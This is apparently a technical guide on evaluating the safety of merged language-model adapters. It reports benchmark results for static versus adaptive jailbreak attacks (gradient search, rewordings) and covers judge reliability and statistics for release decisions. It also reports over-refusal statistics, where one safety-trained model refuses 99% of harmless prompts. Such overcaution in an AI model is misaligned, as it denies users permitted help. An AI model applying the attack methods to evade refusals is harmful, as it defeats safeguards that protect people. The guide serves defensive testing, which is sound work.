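Switching adapters at run time is harder to test because many combinations can occur. The best protection is to have the serving software enforce a list of permitted combinations, so that untested ones cannot run. The list should be short because each combination needs its own test: three adapters can conflict even when every pair passes. If there isn't time to test the whole list at once, testing should start with combinations that lack the safety adapter or include an adapter that weakened refusal on its own, then move to those that handle dangerous subjects or the most requests.

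Adaptive tests can wait until a combination has passed the cheaper fixed list. A merge that readily answers plain harmful requests has already failed.

### Keeping tuning and test data apart

A search over coefficients favours merges that score well by chance, and the effect can be large. Suppose a developer tests 25 merges on 100 requests each, and every merge has a true attack success rate of 8%. If chance affects the results independently, there is a 90% probability that at least one merge scores 4% or lower. In practice, the merges would be tested on the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

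*Audit Before You Merge* describes a good way to split the data. It uses 50 GSM8K training problems to study the effect of each layer and another 200 to choose settings, and keeps the 1,319 test problems for a single final run. It also notes that many published methods tune and test on the same data.

Safety requests need a more careful split than mathematics problems because collections of them often contain several wordings of the same request. If one wording is in the tuning set and another is in the final test, the test partly repeats the tuning set. All wordings of a request should go into the same set, and neither set should contain requests from the safety adapter's training data.

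If a merged model fails the final test and the developer uses the result to repair the merge, the test requests become tuning data. The repaired merge then has to be tested on new requests, so it is worth holding back two final test sets from the start.

### SkillSafe-Bench

Unlike a static test, an adaptive test varies each request to find a version the model will answer. Some adaptive tests use the model's gradients to find text to add to the request. Others try several standard rewordings, have a second language model revise the request after a refusal, or spread the request over a conversation. Adaptive tests matter because refusal often depends on the first few words of a response, which may change when the request does.

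*When Skills Meet Safety* introduced SkillSafe-Bench in August 2026, which compares static and adaptive results for merged models. Its main experiment used three base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3). Each was merged separately with a harmless mathematics adapter and with a decensored model, using four merge rules and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, for a total of 120 merged models (3 × 2 × 4 × 5).

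Every merged model responded to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, scored each response, and an attack counted as successful only if both judged the response harmful. The evaluation also measured GSM8K accuracy, so that a merged model would not be counted as safe just because it had stopped working.

On the static test, the skill and the base model affected attack success much more than the merge rule did. The mathematics adapter lowered attack success from 19.5% to around 10% on Qwen, and from 17% to around 7% on Llama. Merging in the decensored models at full strength raised it to about 60% on Qwen and 53% on Llama. On Mistral, which started at 48%, both kinds of merge raised it to between 50% and 67%. Results from the four merge rules were within 3.5 percentage points of each other on Qwen and Llama.

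That agreement is weak evidence about merges of several adapters, because each of the 120 models combined a base model with only one skill. TIES, for example, had no sign conflicts to resolve. SkillSafe-Bench therefore measures how a single update affects a base model's safeguards, not how adapters interfere with each other. It also has no test for over-refusal or bias.

The adaptive test used the gradient search on a random 50 of the 400 requests. A later comparison covered three more base models, using six standard wordings of each request instead. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the base models and for merges with the mathematics adapter at a coefficient of 0.6.

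| Base model | Adaptive test | Base: static | Base: adaptive | Merge: static | Merge: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gradient search | 24 | 48 | 10 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient search | 20 | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient search | 50 | 50 | 64 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewordings | 8 | 54 | 14 | 70 |
| Phi-4-mini | Rewordings | 12 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewordings | 2 | 64 | 2 | 60 |

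The static rates in the first three rows come from the same 50 requests as the adaptive rates, while those in the last three rows come from all 400 requests.

A low compliance rate on the static test doesn't guarantee a low rate on the adaptive test. The Gemma merge complied with only 2% of the plain requests, the best result in the table, but with 60% after rewording. Phi-4-mini's merge complied with more of the plain requests but was far more robust to rewording.

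### Inherited weakness and merge damage

The merged Gemma model rose from 2% to 60% under this test, but the unmerged model was already at 64%, so merging did not create the weakness. A developer who tested only the merged model would have wrongly blamed the merge.

The same holds for the smaller Qwen model. Attack success rose 18 points on its merged model, from 10% to 28%, but 24 points on the base model, from 24% to 48%. Measuring merge damage requires comparing the merged model with the base model under the same adaptive test. In that comparison, attack success was lower on the merged model by 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 10 for Llama, 4 for Gemma and 2 for Phi-4-mini.

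These falls are weak evidence that merging makes models more robust. With 50 requests, a 2-point fall is one request, and the authors attribute much of the larger improvement to scoring. Merging may also have damaged some models, since the larger Qwen model's rate rose from 54% to 70%. That rise is only eight requests and could be chance, but a developer who saw it should test more requests before deploying the merge.

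Projection with SubSafe-Merge did not remove the inherited weakness on either Mistral or Qwen. Reworded attacks on the repaired Qwen merge succeeded 76% of the time, the same rate as on the base model. If the base model fails the adaptive test, the developer needs new safety training, protection outside the model or a different base model.

The two kinds of adaptive test can give very different results on the same model. On the Gemma merge, rewordings succeeded on 60% of requests and the gradient search on only 4%. On Phi-4-mini, rewordings succeeded on 14% and the gradient search on 32%. A low rate under one test may only mean that the test was poorly suited to the model, so a developer should use at least two kinds. Even then, the result is a lower limit on what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

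The search can also miss requests that succeed without it. With the decensored model merged into Qwen at full strength, static attacks succeeded 66% of the time, but the gradient search succeeded only 58% of the time. An attacker would try the plain request too, so it makes sense to count a request as a safety failure if any version of it succeeds.

### When the judge is wrong

Most of these rates come from language models that judge other models' responses. To check their judges, the authors of *When Skills Meet Safety* labelled 100 responses by hand. The two-judge rule agreed with them on 84. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's κ:

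κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement was about 53%, so κ = (0.84 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.66.

The HarmBench classifier alone did better, at 0.78, and Llama Guard alone did worse, at 0.42. Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses every harmful response that either judge overlooks. This requirement may suit comparing many models. For a release decision, where missing a harmful response is the more serious error, having a person read everything that either judge flags is safer.

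A judge's κ from one experiment may not apply to another. Llama Guard 3 had a κ of 0.90 on 97 responses in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), more than twice its κ in SkillSafe-Bench.

A judge with a high κ can still give a badly wrong attack success rate. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, reports a κ of 0.81 for its judge on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. If a judge with the same error rates scored a merged model that gave harmful answers to 5% of requests, it would flag almost all of those answers and 13.7% of the rest, giving a measured rate of about 18%. False alarms make up a larger share of the measured rate when the model is safer.

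Adaptive tests make judging harder because they can produce odd responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses, most of them from adaptive attacks on four models. An automatic judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but the human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases (22%). On a balanced selection of the responses, four other judges, including both of those in SkillSafe-Bench, did little better than guessing. The selection was unusually difficult because it contained only responses that one judge had already flagged, and for the same reason it gives no estimate of how much harm judges miss. Agreement among the judges was not reliable evidence that they were right, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

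People can correct a judge's bias by labelling a random sample of the responses it scored. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 300 responses, or 10%. In a random 60 of the 300, the judge flags 7 and people find 5 harmful, so the judge's rate is too high by 2 ÷ 60, or 3.3 percentage points. The corrected rate is 6.7%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many automatic scores with a few human ones. The sample has to be random because labelling only the flagged responses would reveal false alarms but no misses.

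*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores gave too many false positives. For yes-or-no scores, a higher κ reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. For ratings on a five-point scale, which some harmfulness graders use, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect.

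The correction saves less work than one might hope. By the formula that Arawjo gives, n human labels among N responses are worth about

n ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge and people. With ρ² = 0.4, 60 labels among 300 responses are worth about 88. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from about that level and too poor to use below 0.2. Automatic judges are still indispensable for tuning, when a developer may have to score thousands of responses. But the final test involves only one merged model, and at a minute each, one person can read 500 responses in a little over eight hours.

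### Safety gains that are not real

Static attack success fell after the mathematics merges, which was surprising because nothing in mathematics training should teach a model to refuse. Most of this apparent improvement turned out to come from the scoring. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, and its official check compares the response with the original. The authors had instead used their two judges, which counted some responses that did not reproduce the text as violations. The official check found no copyright violations in the base models or the mathematics merges, so the merges had mostly stopped giving responses that the judges wrongly counted.

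The artefact also hid part of the difference between the static and adaptive tests. Thirteen of the 50 requests were about copyright, and without them the average gap for Qwen's mathematics merges grew from 17 to 25 points. Breaking down results by type of request takes little effort and can catch such errors. Unexpected improvements should be checked as carefully as losses.

A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing nearly everything. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two safety-training methods with similar attack success rates on HarmBench. On 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, one of the resulting models refused 66% and the other 99%. The base model refused 53%, mostly because the test's designers picked prompts that popular models tend to refuse, so the change from the base model is more informative than the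 refusal rate itself.

Over-refusal tests miss some broken models. A model that answers everything with a single letter, like some that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained, refuses nothing and can still score well on a multiple-choice task, so someone should also read a few dozen ordinary responses.

### How much a small test can show

If a merge fails on 5 of 50 harmful requests, its measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. This is the 95% Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single rate with fewer than 100 items:

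[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n the number of requests and z = 1.96. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2 to 18% for the same result. With 0 failures in 50 requests, it wrongly gives an interval from 0 to 0, while the Wilson interval extends to 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the familiar method is also unreliable for comparing two models on a small test.

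The interval narrows slowly as requests are added. With 50 failures in 500 requests, it runs from about 8% to 13%. These intervals cover only chance variation in which requests were chosen, not errors by the judge. They also assume that the requests are independent, so ten wordings of one request should not count as ten requests.

Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which resample the results many times, for tests this small. In the simulations they were too narrow almost everywhere.

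### Comparing before and after

Because the base and merged models answer the same requests, a developer can compare them request by request, which is usually more precise than comparing their overall rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that two models tend to get the same questions wrong, and that pairing their results removes this shared variation.

In this invented example, a base model and a merged model each answer 300 harmful requests.

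| | Merged model: safe | Merged model: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: safe | 266 | 16 |
| Base model: harmful | 4 | 14 |

The base model gave 18 harmful answers (6%) and the merged model gave 30 (10%). The models behaved alike on 280 requests. Of the 20 on which they differed, the merged model did worse on 16 and better on 4. If merging had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.2% of the time. This figure comes from the exact version of McNemar's test, which the software package *evalci* (2026) uses when fewer than 25 pairs differ. Arawjo prefers the mid-p test, a slightly less cautious version, which gives 0.7%. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.07, which many people would dismiss.

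The size of the increase matters more than the p-value. If b requests became harmful and c became safe, the Bonett–Price method, Arawjo's choice for paired results, first calculates

d = (b − c) ÷ (n + 2)

and then the interval

d ± 1.96 × √{[(b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − d²] ÷ (n + 2)}

For b = 16, c = 4 and n = 300, the increase is between 1 and 7 percentage points.

A high p-value doesn't establish that a merge is safe. Suppose that in a test of 50 requests, merging turns 3 safe responses harmful and 1 harmful response safe. The p-value is 0.63, but the confidence interval for the change in the harmful response rate runs from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 13. A developer who wants to rule out an increase of more than 3 points needs the upper end of the interval to be below 3, and this test is far too small to show that.

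SkillSafe-Bench used the same kind of pairing to compare static and adaptive results. For Qwen's mathematics merge at 0.6, eight requests succeeded only under the adaptive test and no requests succeeded only under the static test (p = 0.008). The published rates of 10% and 28% imply a difference of nine requests, not eight. A second round of scoring may explain the discrepancy, since it changed another result by one request. SkillSafe-Bench made 21 such comparisons without adjusting for their number, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the same pattern appeared under other kinds of attack.

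### An invented release decision

A developer wants to merge a safety adapter, a coding adapter and a legal adapter into one model. Before looking at any results, the developer sets the limits in the table. All the numbers are invented, and the rates are percentages from the tuning data.

| Measure | Limit | Base model | First merge | Repaired merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, static | At most 6 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
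| Attack success, adaptive | At most 25 | 38 | 33 | 22 |
| Over-refusal | At most 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | At least 85 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| Safety retention | At least 0.80 | – | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Coding retention | At least 0.80 | – | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Legal retention | At least 0.80 | – | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The first merge is safer than the base model but meets neither attack limit. The safety adapter alone lowered static attack success to 4%, and the merge lost 70% of that improvement, although its average retention of 0.73 might seem tolerable.

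The single-adapter tests suggest that the coding adapter is the cause. The legal adapter left static attack success at 14%, while the coding adapter raised it to 21%. With a likely cause identified, the developer decides to repair the merge instead of rejecting it. The coding adapter barely overlaps with the narrow safety subspace, so projection would remove almost nothing. The developer instead lowers the adapter's coefficient from 1 to 0.7, which reduces coding skill somewhat but brings every measure within its limit.

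The developer then runs the final test on the repaired merge, using 500 harmful requests that were not used in tuning and new questions for the other measures. Two people read all the responses to the harmful requests and find 24 harmful ones, or 4.8%. The interval is 3.2 to 7.0%, and the developer had required its upper end to be below 8%. None of the 24 contains seriously dangerous instructions, which would have blocked the release regardless of the total. The adaptive, over-refusal, bias and retention results are also within their limits, so the developer accepts the merge.

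With 40 harmful responses, the interval would have reached almost 11%. The developer would then have had to repair the merge again and test it on the second held-back set. The developer would have been right to reject the merge if the model met the attack limits only with a coding coefficient so low that little coding skill remained. In that case, the developer could keep the coding adapter separate, with its own safety test, or leave it out. If the base model with only the safety adapter had failed the adaptive limit, the developer would have had to improve the safety adapter or change the base model before merging anything else.

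### When to test again

An accepted result applies only to the combination tested. The developer should repeat the final test after changing an adapter, a coefficient, the base model or the number format, and after retraining an adapter, even on the same data. The same applies to changes outside the weights, such as a new system prompt, temperature or gate threshold. The developer should also repeat the fingerprint check on the adapter files before each release.

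Developers can screen minor changes with a smaller set of requests, as long as they run the full test before release. If the judge changes, the developer should rescore the old model's saved responses with the new judge, because otherwise a difference between judges could look like a difference between models. New kinds of attack are a reason to repeat the adaptive test even if the model has not changed. The developer should also run this test on the base model to tell whether any weakness came from the merge.
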